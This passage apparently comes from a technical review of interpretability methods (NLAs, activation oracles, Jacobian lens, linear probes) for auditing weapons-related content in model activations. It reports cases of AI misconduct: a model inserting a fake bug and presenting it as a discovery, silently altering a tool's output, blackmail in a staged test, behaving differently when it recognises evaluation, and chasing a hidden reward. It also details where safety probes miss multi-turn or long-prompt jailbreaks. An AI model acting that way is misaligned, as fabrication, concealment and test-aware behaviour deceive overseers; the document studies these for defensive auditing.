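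The theme might not survive a different warm start. Claude's instructions were to write nonsense related to the text, and its false summaries usually stayed near the subject. When summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. So the verbalizer learned from summaries with roughly the right subjects and the wrong facts. The experiment didn't test summaries that consistently describe one subject as another, for example pesticides as weapons.

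There is some evidence that reconstruction wouldn't correct such an error. These NLAs typically write three paragraphs, the last of which describes the final token. Earlier work found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two, which often describe the subject and genre, makes almost no difference. Training would then do little to keep those two paragraphs accurate. But Dingeto found that reconstruction depended mostly on the general subject. Both findings could be right if the last paragraph usually conveys the subject as well.

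An auditor using a more accurate NLA, such as the one for Opus 4.6, could probably trust a broad theme such as "toxic substances" for prompt B. To trust "weapons", the auditor would have to assume that the verbalizer had chosen correctly between closely related subjects, which the tests above do little to support.

### When the auditor already knows the topic

An auditor who already knows to look for weapons can use a probe for that topic alone and doesn't need a free-form description. Chalnev compared the two approaches on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. He trained a linear probe on the last token's activation for each of six classification tasks. He also had his decoder describe the same activation, and GPT-5 answered the classification question from that description. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

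| What the question was about | Probe | Decoder's description |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a news item is about sport | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The descriptions kept the topic of a news item almost as well as the probe did, but lost much of the information about sentiment and gender. When Chalnev averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text, the probe for gender improved to 96.2%, while the descriptions reached only 70.8%. The descriptions also failed on language, partly because the decoder was trained only on English text. A decoder trained on several languages scored 78.5%, still 21 points below the probe.

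The gap was even larger in Chalnev's arithmetic test. On multiplications with two-digit answers, the probe identified the first digit every time. That digit appeared in only 52% of the decoder's descriptions, and the full answer appeared in none.

A decoder's description has room for only a few facts. It will usually include the main subject, so a description of prompt A would probably mention weapons. In prompt B, a link to weapons would be secondary at most, like a person's gender in a biography, and a decoder could easily leave it out even if the activation contained it.

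The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because each was trained on labelled examples of its own task and the decoder was not. Bauer and colleagues removed much of this advantage by training activation oracles narrowly on particular tasks. These oracles could usually match linear probes but never significantly outperformed them.

Pan and colleagues' decoder beat linear probes on factual relations, but it could supply answers such as a country's currency from its own knowledge. A linear probe can link Italy to the euro only if its training examples teach that link. This limit makes a probe worse at answering questions but better for finding out what the target model represents. A probe also has no general knowledge of the military uses of chemicals, so it can't infer weapons from pesticide the way a decoder can.

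Probes have also found differences that oracles missed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes probes trained to distinguish activations from six models, five with different Taboo words and one without a secret. The probes succeeded even when all the models processed identical text. They also succeeded on prompts unrelated to the game, from which the oracles recovered no secret word. But each word was taught to only one model, so a probe may have detected some other trace of that model's finetuning instead of the word. A better test would be to train the probe on some models with a given word and try it on others that learned the same word separately.

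Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that linear probes have limits too, since they may miss information stored in a nonlinear form, which an NLA could in principle read. An NLA may also miss information that a probe could read, because a model may be unable to put some of its internal information into words. The paper's example is a model with a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but the model can't describe.

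Probes are also preferable for routine monitoring because they require less computation. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and its developers consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

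### Probes for weapons content in deployed systems

These savings led Anthropic to use a probe in its defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe that reads activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They set its threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the model's safeguards, and it missed harmful answers in about 1.4% of them.

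The probe did almost as well as a finetuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a far more expensive classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This suggests that questions about toxic chemicals would be a common source of false alarms, though the researchers don't give a figure.

A probe of this kind is also the first stage of a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe picked out were flagged. The developers could accept so many false alarms from the probe because each one led only to a second check. An auditor who doesn't know a weapons probe's threshold can therefore learn little from the fact that it fired.

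Google DeepMind has published more detailed error rates, but for cyberattacks rather than weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares simple linear probes with more elaborate ones and with Gemini models that read the prompt as text. The work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The table shows some results for a simple probe, the probe the researchers selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

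| Test material | Type of error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful requests | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that become harmful over several turns | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

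The harmless security questions include requests to explain how a well-known data breach happened. Prompt A is the equivalent for weapons, a factual question about the history of a dangerous subject. The selected probe raised false alarms on the harmless security questions almost ten times as often as on ordinary requests, even though its training data included similar harmless questions. An auditor who relied on a false-alarm rate measured on everyday traffic would therefore have far too much confidence in an alarm on A or B.

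The misses show how much a probe depends on its training material. The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage barely changes the average when the prompt is hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The selected probe scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score, which largely solved this problem, but it still missed about a quarter of the requests that became harmful gradually.

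None of these figures measures how well a probe can detect weapons as a topic. The developers trained their probes to detect harmful requests or exchanges, so the probes should not flag prompt A, even though the target model almost certainly represents weapons while answering it. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their approach with a system at OpenAI whose first stage checks only whether the content is related to biology. To check a decoder's claim about weapons, an auditor would need a topic probe, which should flag the treaty question but not harmless questions about poisonous household products.

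### What a probe leaves out

A topic probe would give a single score for weapons, so the treaty question, a war novel and a warning about a dangerous chemical could all score the same, although the model represents something different in each case. An auditor could train more probes to tell these cases apart, but would have to think of each one beforehand and collect examples of it. A decoder can suggest that the content concerns a treaty or a hazard, though such specific claims are the ones it most often gets wrong.

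A probe also can't find a topic that nobody thought to look for. Opus 4.6 took a user writing in English for a Russian speaker, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have thought of a question that showed them how early this happened.

Anthropic's researchers therefore use NLAs mainly to form hypotheses, which they then check with other methods. If a description of prompt B mentioned weapons, an auditor could run a weapons probe on the same activation. A high score would make the description more credible, as long as the probe scored low on other questions about poisons. A low score would suggest that the link to weapons came from the decoder, although the activation might still represent weapons in a nonlinear form that the probe can't detect.

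## Whether encoding a topic amounts to being concerned with it

Suppose a user asks for help making a chemical weapon, the model refuses, and a decoder and a probe both correctly show that the model's activation encodes weapons. To refuse this request but still answer prompt A, the model has to distinguish a request for a weapon from a question about a treaty, and it will almost certainly represent weapons in doing so. A model that was about to help would represent them too, so an auditor who saw only "chemical weapons" in the decoded text couldn't tell whether the model was about to refuse or help.

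Bayes' rule makes this more exact. Finding the topic in the decoded text multiplies the odds that the model means to help rather than refuse by

P(weapons mentioned | model means to help) / P(weapons mentioned | model means to refuse)

With invented figures of 95% and 90%, the odds would rise by only about 6%.

A model might also refuse because a request resembles harmful requests in general, without representing the kind of harm involved, so a refusal need not involve representing the topic. But some evidence suggests that avoiding a subject does involve representing it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe a task in which the model relied on its earlier-layer representation of a concept when it had to avoid mentioning the concept, but not when it had to name it. Refusing a request differs from avoiding a word, but both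 require the model to keep track of what it is avoiding.

### One word in several roles

The word "fake" appeared in the Jacobian lens in three of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, each time for a different reason. In the blackmail scenario, it indicated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised the situation as staged. In another test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. As the model read them, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "poison", apparently because the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. In the third, Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. A keyword search for deception would have flagged all three cases, although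 the word referred to the situation in the first, someone else's deception in the second and the model's own in the third.

The words that appear alongside a topic can help show whether the model is concerned with it. In the medication example, the user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and the lens showed "WARNING" and "dangerous". When the dose in the prompt was instead 1,000 mg, a standard dose, the lens showed "safe" and "safely" at the same token. In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the lens showed only words like "pain" and "feels" for either dose. The warning words therefore reflected an assessment of the dose, and similar words next to "weapons" might indicate caution.

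The Jacobian lens, like the logit lens, doesn't show how the words it lists are related. "Weapons", "dangerous" and "help" could mean that helping would be dangerous, or that the model is helping with something dangerous. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An NLA can express the relation, for example by writing that the model is preparing to refuse a request for a weapon, but its training may do little to test whether the stated relation is correct.

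### Picking out a state and explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. They divide descriptions into identifying clauses, which pick out the activation, and characterizing clauses, which state what it does. In their example, a description links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part would not make the reconstruction less accurate, and replacing it with a false claim would affect accuracy only insofar as the new words shifted the rebuilt vector.

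A decoder might describe an activation with two clauses, "a request for a chemical weapon" and "the model is preparing to refuse". The first identifies the topic, and the second characterizes what the model is doing with it. If the reconstructor needed only the first clause, the second could be changed to "the model is preparing to help" without making the reconstruction worse.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an intervention by Anthropic researchers on Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph, which maps how internal features contribute to one another and to the output, showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers then suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This tested the claim that Texas was a step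 towards Austin, because the answer might not have changed to "Sacramento".

Reconstruction involves no such prediction. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model reached its answer. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would rate them equally. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this case is idealised, because a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would not produce identical vectors. They add that the features in the Dallas experiment belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate Haiku. However, the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku itself, so the test did not depend entirely on the substitute.

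Their argument is strongest for claims about what a model does with information after the layer the NLA reads. Two models could be identical up to layer 40 but have different later layers, so that one refuses the weapons request and the other helps. Their activations at layer 40 would be the same while they read the request, so an NLA would describe them the same way and reconstruct them equally well. A description that stated what the model was going to do would be wrong about one of them, and no improvement in reconstruction could correct this.

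The argument is weaker if the activation already contains the decision. Just before the reply begins, a model's activation probably differs depending on whether it is about to refuse or help. If the reconstructor has learned to associate "refuse" and "help" with these different vectors, the wrong word will make the reconstruction worse. Šekrst and Geld accept that characterizing words can move the reconstruction, but reply that the score depends only on that movement, not on whether the words are true. That is correct, but true words may still tend to move the reconstruction closer to the original activation.

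How often they do so is unknown, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran deletion tests only on claims about the input text. The NLA that started from false summaries still reconstructed well, so good reconstruction may not mean that an explanation is accurate. A good reconstruction is therefore some evidence that an activation represents weapons, weaker evidence that the model is preparing to refuse, and no evidence about how later layers use either kind of information.

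Šekrst and Geld see the same gap in the evaluation-awareness study. It showed that NLA descriptions vary with differences between tests and real use, but a state that represented only artificial wording or benchmark format might produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not by itself show that the model believes it is being tested.

### Editing a description and steering with the result

Researchers can also use an NLA to intervene, which goes some way towards answering this criticism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a rhyme. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout this description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".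 They passed the original description z and the edited description z′ through the reconstructor R and took the difference:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They then added this difference to the activation h at the line break, and nowhere else:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

At steering strengths (α) of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. The researchers put the success rate at about 50%, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

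They also tried replacing the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", but only with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had found rhyme planning. The replacement may have failed on Opus 4.6 because the plan matters most at another layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

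The rhyme experiment shows that the edited content can affect the output. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely wherever it fit. Changing "refuse" to "help" in a description would have the same weakness in a weapons case.

The second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one when the formula was included. It never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did include the fact that even numbers earned one.

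Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at a single token, the closing angle bracket of the tag in the system prompt. They averaged the resulting difference vectors over five descriptions and added the average to the activation at that token. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and it answered only with numbers.

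### A belief or a represented instruction

The steering probably did more than promote a particular word, because the edit didn't replace "even" with "odd" or insert a number to output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured a belief the model had formed about the situation before it chose a number.

Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

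Steering that only weakened Opus 4.6's representation of the reward could also have produced this result, because the model always gave odd numbers when the prompt contained no reward formula. The comparison with a random vector shows that the direction of the steering mattered, but not that the model came to represent a penalty. Asking for any integer would be a better test. A model that represented a penalty for even numbers should then favor odd ones, but a weaker representation of the reward would give it no reason to.

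Researchers could also test whether the steering changed only a tendency to output odd numbers. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with countries, swapping the pattern for France with the one for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the right answer for China each time. Over 192 trials with various topics and questions, the answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 76, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. If the reward edit also changed the model's answers about which numbers earn points, it would have altered more than a preference for certain outputs.

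Steering tests would still not separate a belief from a represented instruction. Separating them would require a prompt that states a rule but gives the model good reason to reject it. The distinction matters for weapons because a model can represent plans that it doesn't share. For example, a model summarizing a thriller may represent the villain's plan to use a weapon, and steering that representation could change the summary.

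A decoder's output sometimes includes signs that the model is representing someone else's point of view. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, including a demon and a cynic, Gurnee and colleagues often found "fictional" or "disclaimer" high in the lens readout at the start of its turn. They didn't find this when the model spoke as Claude. Such words next to a weapons plan would be a reason not to attribute the plan to the model, though their absence would be much weaker evidence that the plan was its own.

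The reward experiment is also fragile. Whether Opus 4.6 gives even numbers depends on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and tiny numerical differences in how the model runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the setup doesn't appear to replicate on the public API, the service through which outside developers use the model. The result is therefore evidence that an edited description can change a choice in one artificial setting, but it's a poor basis for general claims about what Opus 4.6 believes.

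### When a mention of deception appears

The order in which things appear is another kind of evidence, as in the case of the calculation tool that returned 492 instead of 491. If Opus 4.6 had planned to deceive the user about the result, we would expect some trace of the plan before the answer. The NLA's output mentioned deception only at the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed a discrepancy. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the question, and when it answered, it drew on both its own result and the tool's but gave its own more weight. The model could have reached 491 this way without intending to deceive.

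Timing alone could not have established this. An NLA can miss content, so the lack of earlier mentions doesn't prove that there was no plan. The model could also have formed an intention just as it answered. And although the system prompt told the model to report results accurately, it also described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, so some thought of concealment would not have been surprising.

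Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar case from the same audit, in which the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value without saying so. The lens showed "hiding" when the model called the tool, before the wrong output came back. There was no error to hide yet, so this early mention of deception doesn't show that the model planned to hide one. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. "Secret" appeared immediately after the wrong output.

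The invented software bug is better evidence of intent because the words appeared in the order one would expect if the model meant to do it. "Panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed course, then "fake" appeared at the verb, and the model's text described what it was adding. An auditor examining weapons content would likewise want to know whether it appeared before the decision it supposedly explains, and whether the model then acted on it.

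Weapons content in activations from a user's message could reflect the text, the model's reaction to it, or both, so it isn't enough to check whether the content appears there or in activations from the model's reply. The medication warning appeared while the model was still reading, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with bereavement. When a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical advice, words such as "sorry" and "grief" often appeared in the lens before the reply began, more so than in the base model.

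### What a model can report and use

A model may encode weapons in a form that it can neither report nor reason with. Gurnee and colleagues studied this by dividing activations into two parts. One part, which they call the J-space, contains whatever a few Jacobian lens directions can account for, usually no more than 25. To represent a concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the resulting vector.

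The researchers then told the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of its representation of that item with the corresponding part of another item's, keeping the size of the change the same in each condition. Replacing the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder did so in only 5%, and this effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

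The J-space also mattered more for reasoning. In 90 questions that involved an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the J-space part of that step changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

This makes NLAs harder to interpret. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations that Gurnee and colleagues measured, so a verbalizer could in principle achieve a high FVE while omitting most of what the model could report. It could also describe weapons-related information from the other 90% or more, which the model might be unable to put into words. The J-space is also an approximation, since each lens direction stands for a single token and many concepts take several tokens to express.

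A concept can also be in the J-space without affecting the task. In the experiment with Spanish text, the name of the language appeared in the lens about as often when the model continued the passage as when it had to name the language, but swapping the name made almost no difference to the continuation.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, although no character counts appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and counts did appear. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but the same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

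According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. Safety-trained models have had a lot of practice at refusing weapons requests, so they might do it partly without the J-space. An auditor could then find no weapons words in the lens's output even though the model had recognised the request. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might miss a well-practised harmful behaviour in the same way.

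Even a word that expresses an attitude may have little effect on behaviour. In one experiment, researchers found which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, for example improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then made its answer begin with the other option. Right after that, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, more so than in the base model or in control conditions such as a wrong capital city. Yet the model still argued for the option it had not preferred in 88% of cases. So finding an internal objection to weapons wouldn't guarantee that the model would refuse to help with them.

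Removing a representation can reveal its role. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for words that marked the situation as staged. The share of responses that called it a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. Recognising the test had therefore helped to prevent blackmail, though even after the removal the model usually declined on ethical grounds. The researchers didn't remove the directions for "leverage" or "blackmail", so the experiment doesn't show what those representations contributed.

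The same method could help interpret weapons content in a refusal. If the model refused less often after researchers removed its representation of weapons, that representation had probably contributed to the refusals. Researchers would also have to check that the model still interpreted the request correctly, because without that representation it might treat the request as a harmless chemistry question.

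## What further finetuning an honest statement about weapons would need

If a decoder makes mistakes about weapons, its developer can train it further. The extra training might teach it to read weapons content more accurately, or only to say "weapons" whenever the question or the text makes that the expected answer.

No published study appears to have measured how accurately a decoder reports weapons content specifically. The closest work tests decoders on dangerous requests in general. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) took 50 actions that a small Llama model normally refuses to help with, such as building a bomb, and wrote jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick the model into helping. They disguised each action in three ways, for example as part of a dream. The decoder received the Llama model's activations from the disguised prompt but not from its reply,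 and had to answer questions like "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" Another language model judged whether the answer showed awareness of the harmful action. With the dream disguise, their main decoder succeeded 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking the Llama model itself, stayed below 30%.

The harmful action was in the prompt, though, so a decoder could succeed by recovering the prompt's words. The researchers also tried three wordings of the question and kept the one that worked best for each method and disguise. Because the test consisted of successful jailbreaks, the 50% doesn't measure how often the decoder would report a bomb when the target's prompt was about an ordinary dream.

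*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test. It used 250 harmful requests from public safety benchmarks, 25 in each of ten categories, and decoded each from a single activation. The paper's decoder scored 0.77 for conveying what the user wanted, compared with 0.54 to 0.66 for three other trained decoders. Answers based on the original text scored 0.99, and answers based on no text scored 0.07. The main results combine all ten categories, so they include no figure for weapons. The requests stated their aims openly, which makes the test more like prompt A, the treaty question, than prompt B, the pesticide question.

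### What could serve as a label

Finetuning needs examples with correct answers, but nobody can observe what an activation is about. In their study of evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the conditions and checking whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. That works for testing a decoder, but it doesn't provide the correct answer for each training example. Researchers therefore substitute something they can observe, and each substitute would teach a decoder something different about weapons.

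The easiest substitute to obtain is a language model's judgment of the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) contains a prompt for a classifier that decides whether a conversation involves chemical weapons. The classifier must answer yes if, for instance, the conversation links toxic chemicals to hostile use, and no if the chemistry clearly serves a permitted purpose, such as medicine or history. Prompts A and B should both get a no, whatever the target represents. A decoder trained on these labels to report the target's internal state would therefore learn to report no weapons content on treaty questions, and to omit any link to weapons that the target had made by itself.

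Instructions can also serve as labels, as they did for Pan and colleagues, but prompt B contains no instruction about weapons for a decoder to recover.

Planted secrets come closer to prompt B because the text need not contain them. A researcher could finetune a model to have a weapons topic that it never mentions, much as the Taboo models have a secret word. The researcher would know what the finetuning was about, but not whether the topic was present in any particular activation. A decoder might also learn to recognise the traces that finetuning on any subject leaves.

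Labels could also be based on what the target does later. Huang and colleagues finetuned their decoder on SynthSys, a dataset of conversations in which the target has assumed something about the user, such as that they are married. The target answers several questions after each conversation, and the conversation is kept only if the answers consistently fit that assumption. An equivalent for weapons would keep a pesticide conversation as a positive example only if the target later treated the product as a possible weapon in several separate answers. This is better evidence than an instruction because it depends on how the target behaved. But the later questions might be what prompts the target to make the connection, and a link that never affected its behaviour would be labelled "no weapons".

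With steering, the researcher adds the content directly. To test whether decoders could report such content, Huang and colleagues wrote two paragraphs for each of 58 concepts, one about the concept and one about something else, and subtracted the second's activations from the first's. They added the difference to the target's activations on the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. Their decoder named relevant concepts much more often than one trained with Pan and colleagues' method, although neither was trained on steered activations.

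An advantage of steering is that it leaves the text unchanged. However, a vector computed from the difference between a paragraph about weapons and one about gardening also captures danger, politics and the style of news reports. A decoder that learned to answer "weapons" for that vector might give the same answer for a warning about bleach.

### Why weapons examples alone would teach one word

Suppose a developer finetunes a decoder on 10,000 activations from texts about weapons, each with the answer "weapons". The decoder can reduce its loss to zero by giving that answer a probability of 1 every time, so the training doesn't require it to use the activations.

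Adding a few other examples helps only slightly. If a share s of the answers is "weapons" and the rest are "not weapons", a decoder that ignores the activations and always gives "weapons" the probability s has an average loss, in bits, of

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

If there are only two possible answers and the decoder has already learned how often each occurs, reading the activations can lower its average loss by at most one bit per example when half the answers are "weapons", and by at most about 0.08 bits when 99% of them are.

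Balancing the answers doesn't remove every shortcut. If all the "weapons" answers come from texts that mention weapons, the decoder can get every example right by text inversion alone. The relevant measure is H(Y | T), the uncertainty that remains about the answer Y once the text T is known. It is zero whenever the text settles the answer, even if the two answers are equally common. To make it greater than zero, the training set must pair the same text with different answers.

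New training data can also improve a decoder on one subject while making it worse on others. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two activation oracles trained by the same method on different data. The second oracle's data came from a project that trains models to read transcripts, with activations substituted for the transcripts. On reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, the second oracle had an AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.808 for the first. But it did worse on the other four tests (for sycophancy, 0.763 compared with 0.829), and its average was lower, at 0.817 compared with 0.849. Some of these differences may be chance, since there was only one oracle of each kind. Still, a developer who tested only for reward hacking would have seen a large improvement and missed the lower scores on the other tests. A developer who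 finetuned on weapons data and tested only on weapons could miss similar declines.

Earlier training can also make a decoder ignore the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four stages of its training and finetuned each version on Pan and colleagues' questions. For comparison, they did the same with models that had first learned only to reproduce up to 50 of the words before an activation. The finetuned verbalizers all did better than a model finetuned on the questions alone, but more NLA training didn't reliably improve them. The comparison models were often as good and took less computation to train. On one test, though, the comparison models with the most practice at reproducing text ignored the question and wrote out the preceding words. On prompt A, such an answer would contain "weapons" and could be mistaken for a correct reading.

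The same finetuning produced the oracle that was sensitive to wording and that invented an explanation about brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their single, narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse. Finetuning a decoder only on versions of "Is the model concerned about weapons?" would use an even narrower set.

### Questions about reasoning the target has not yet written

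Bauer and colleagues tried to write questions that an oracle could answer only by reading the activations. Each question had to be solvable, meaning that the activations plausibly contain the answer, and targeted, meaning that recovering the nearby text isn't enough to answer it.

To meet both requirements, the researchers collected reasoning from the target model and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece in two. Claude then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. When they replaced Pan and colleagues' questions with these and kept the rest of the original recipe, the oracle improved across the researchers' benchmark and gave more specific answers.

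With a longer version of prompt B, the target might first list what the pesticide contains and, a few sentences later, discuss whether a treaty restricts the substance. A question about what the target will discuss next would have a known answer, because the target went on to write it. The oracle would have to answer from activations that came before any mention of the treaty.

An oracle is a language model, so once it has recovered "pesticide", it can guess what usually comes next in such reasoning and still be right without having read the target's plan. The labels also cover only what the target eventually writes. The method therefore provides no examples of weapons content that the target never writes down, which is what an auditor mainly wants a decoder for.

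Bauer and colleagues made three other changes. The original oracles learned to predict nearby words from web pages, which the target had read but not written. Bauer and colleagues replaced these pages with reasoning that the target wrote (on-policy data), because they expected activations to contain more information about upcoming text when the target was about to write it. Averaged over three training runs, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.274, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The new questions produced a larger gain.

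They also doubled the strength with which the activation enters the oracle. This made little difference overall but raised the score on a test for invented details from 79% to 85%. They suspect the stronger signal helps because a single token normally has little influence on a language model's output. They are less sure of this change than of the others.

The third change was to provide activations from several layers at once. This lowered the training loss but did not substantially improve test results. An oracle can therefore improve at its training task without becoming more useful, so a falling loss on weapons examples would be weak evidence that a decoder had learned to read weapons content. Bauer and colleagues describe the overall improvement in invented and vague answers as modest.

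### Rewarding better answers

Supervised training shows a decoder which answers to give. A developer could instead let it produce several answers and reward the better ones, but this requires a way to judge which are better.

Bauer and colleagues tried this with a language model as judge. They first used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. They hoped to make the oracle follow instructions more closely and give fewer invented or vague answers. The results were unstable, and the oracle often ended up giving nearly the same output every time. The judge had trouble telling good answers from bad ones, even with written criteria. They then tried reinforcement learning, with a judge that checked whether an answer was specific, informative, on topic and not obviously wrong, and whether it changed when the activations changed. This brought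 no significant gain either.

A judge would be no better at deciding whether "the model is linking this pesticide to weapons" is a good answer for prompt B. It can tell from the text that the sentence is specific and plausible, but not whether it is true.

Zhao and colleagues succeeded with DPO by giving the decoder a task with a checkable answer. Their decoder doesn't receive a question. It tries to write out the text that produced the activation, and a separate model, which sees neither the activation nor the original text, answers questions from this reconstruction. For each activation h, the decoder wrote eight reconstructions. The researchers scored them by how well the other model could answer questions about the general meaning and the details, and by how many names and numbers matched the original. They then took a better reconstruction z⁺ and a worse one z⁻ and trained the decoder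 to minimise

−log σ( β · [ log(π(z⁺|h) / π₀(z⁺|h)) − log(π(z⁻|h) / π₀(z⁻|h)) ] )

Here π is the probability the decoder gives to a reconstruction, π₀ is that probability before this round of training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π₀. The loss falls when the better text gains probability relative to the worse one.

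The average score of a four-billion-parameter decoder reading a different, larger model rose from 0.389 to 0.624 after four rounds. The best competing decoder scored 0.492. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether seeing good examples was enough to explain the improvement. In a smaller experiment, finetuning on only the better reconstructions barely changed the score for general meaning (0.254 to 0.257), while one round of DPO with the same rewards raised it to 0.334. Most of the gain therefore came from contrasting better answers with worse ones. This is a good reason to give a weapons decoder near misses as well as correct answers, for example "the model is considering a weapon" alongside "the model is considering a poison".

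After four rounds of training, more than a third of this decoder's outputs consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from 1.5%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested decoders on one-sentence summaries of patient notes. The three competing decoders invented patient names in 87% to 99% of cases, and theirs did so in 10%. It probably helps that a separate model answers the questions and can find no name if the reconstruction contains none. DPO doesn't seem to be the reason, because the figure was 6% before DPO. Their decoder recovered the right name only 3% of the time, but for a sensitive topic a missing detail usually does less harm than a false one.

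This reward is limited for weapons because it compares everything with the original text. If the target linked the pesticide in prompt B to weapons and the decoder included that link, the decoder's reconstruction would match the text less well and would tend to score lower than one that left the link out. Bazzani and Mossing's reward for claims that the text supports had a similar effect on concepts added by steering.

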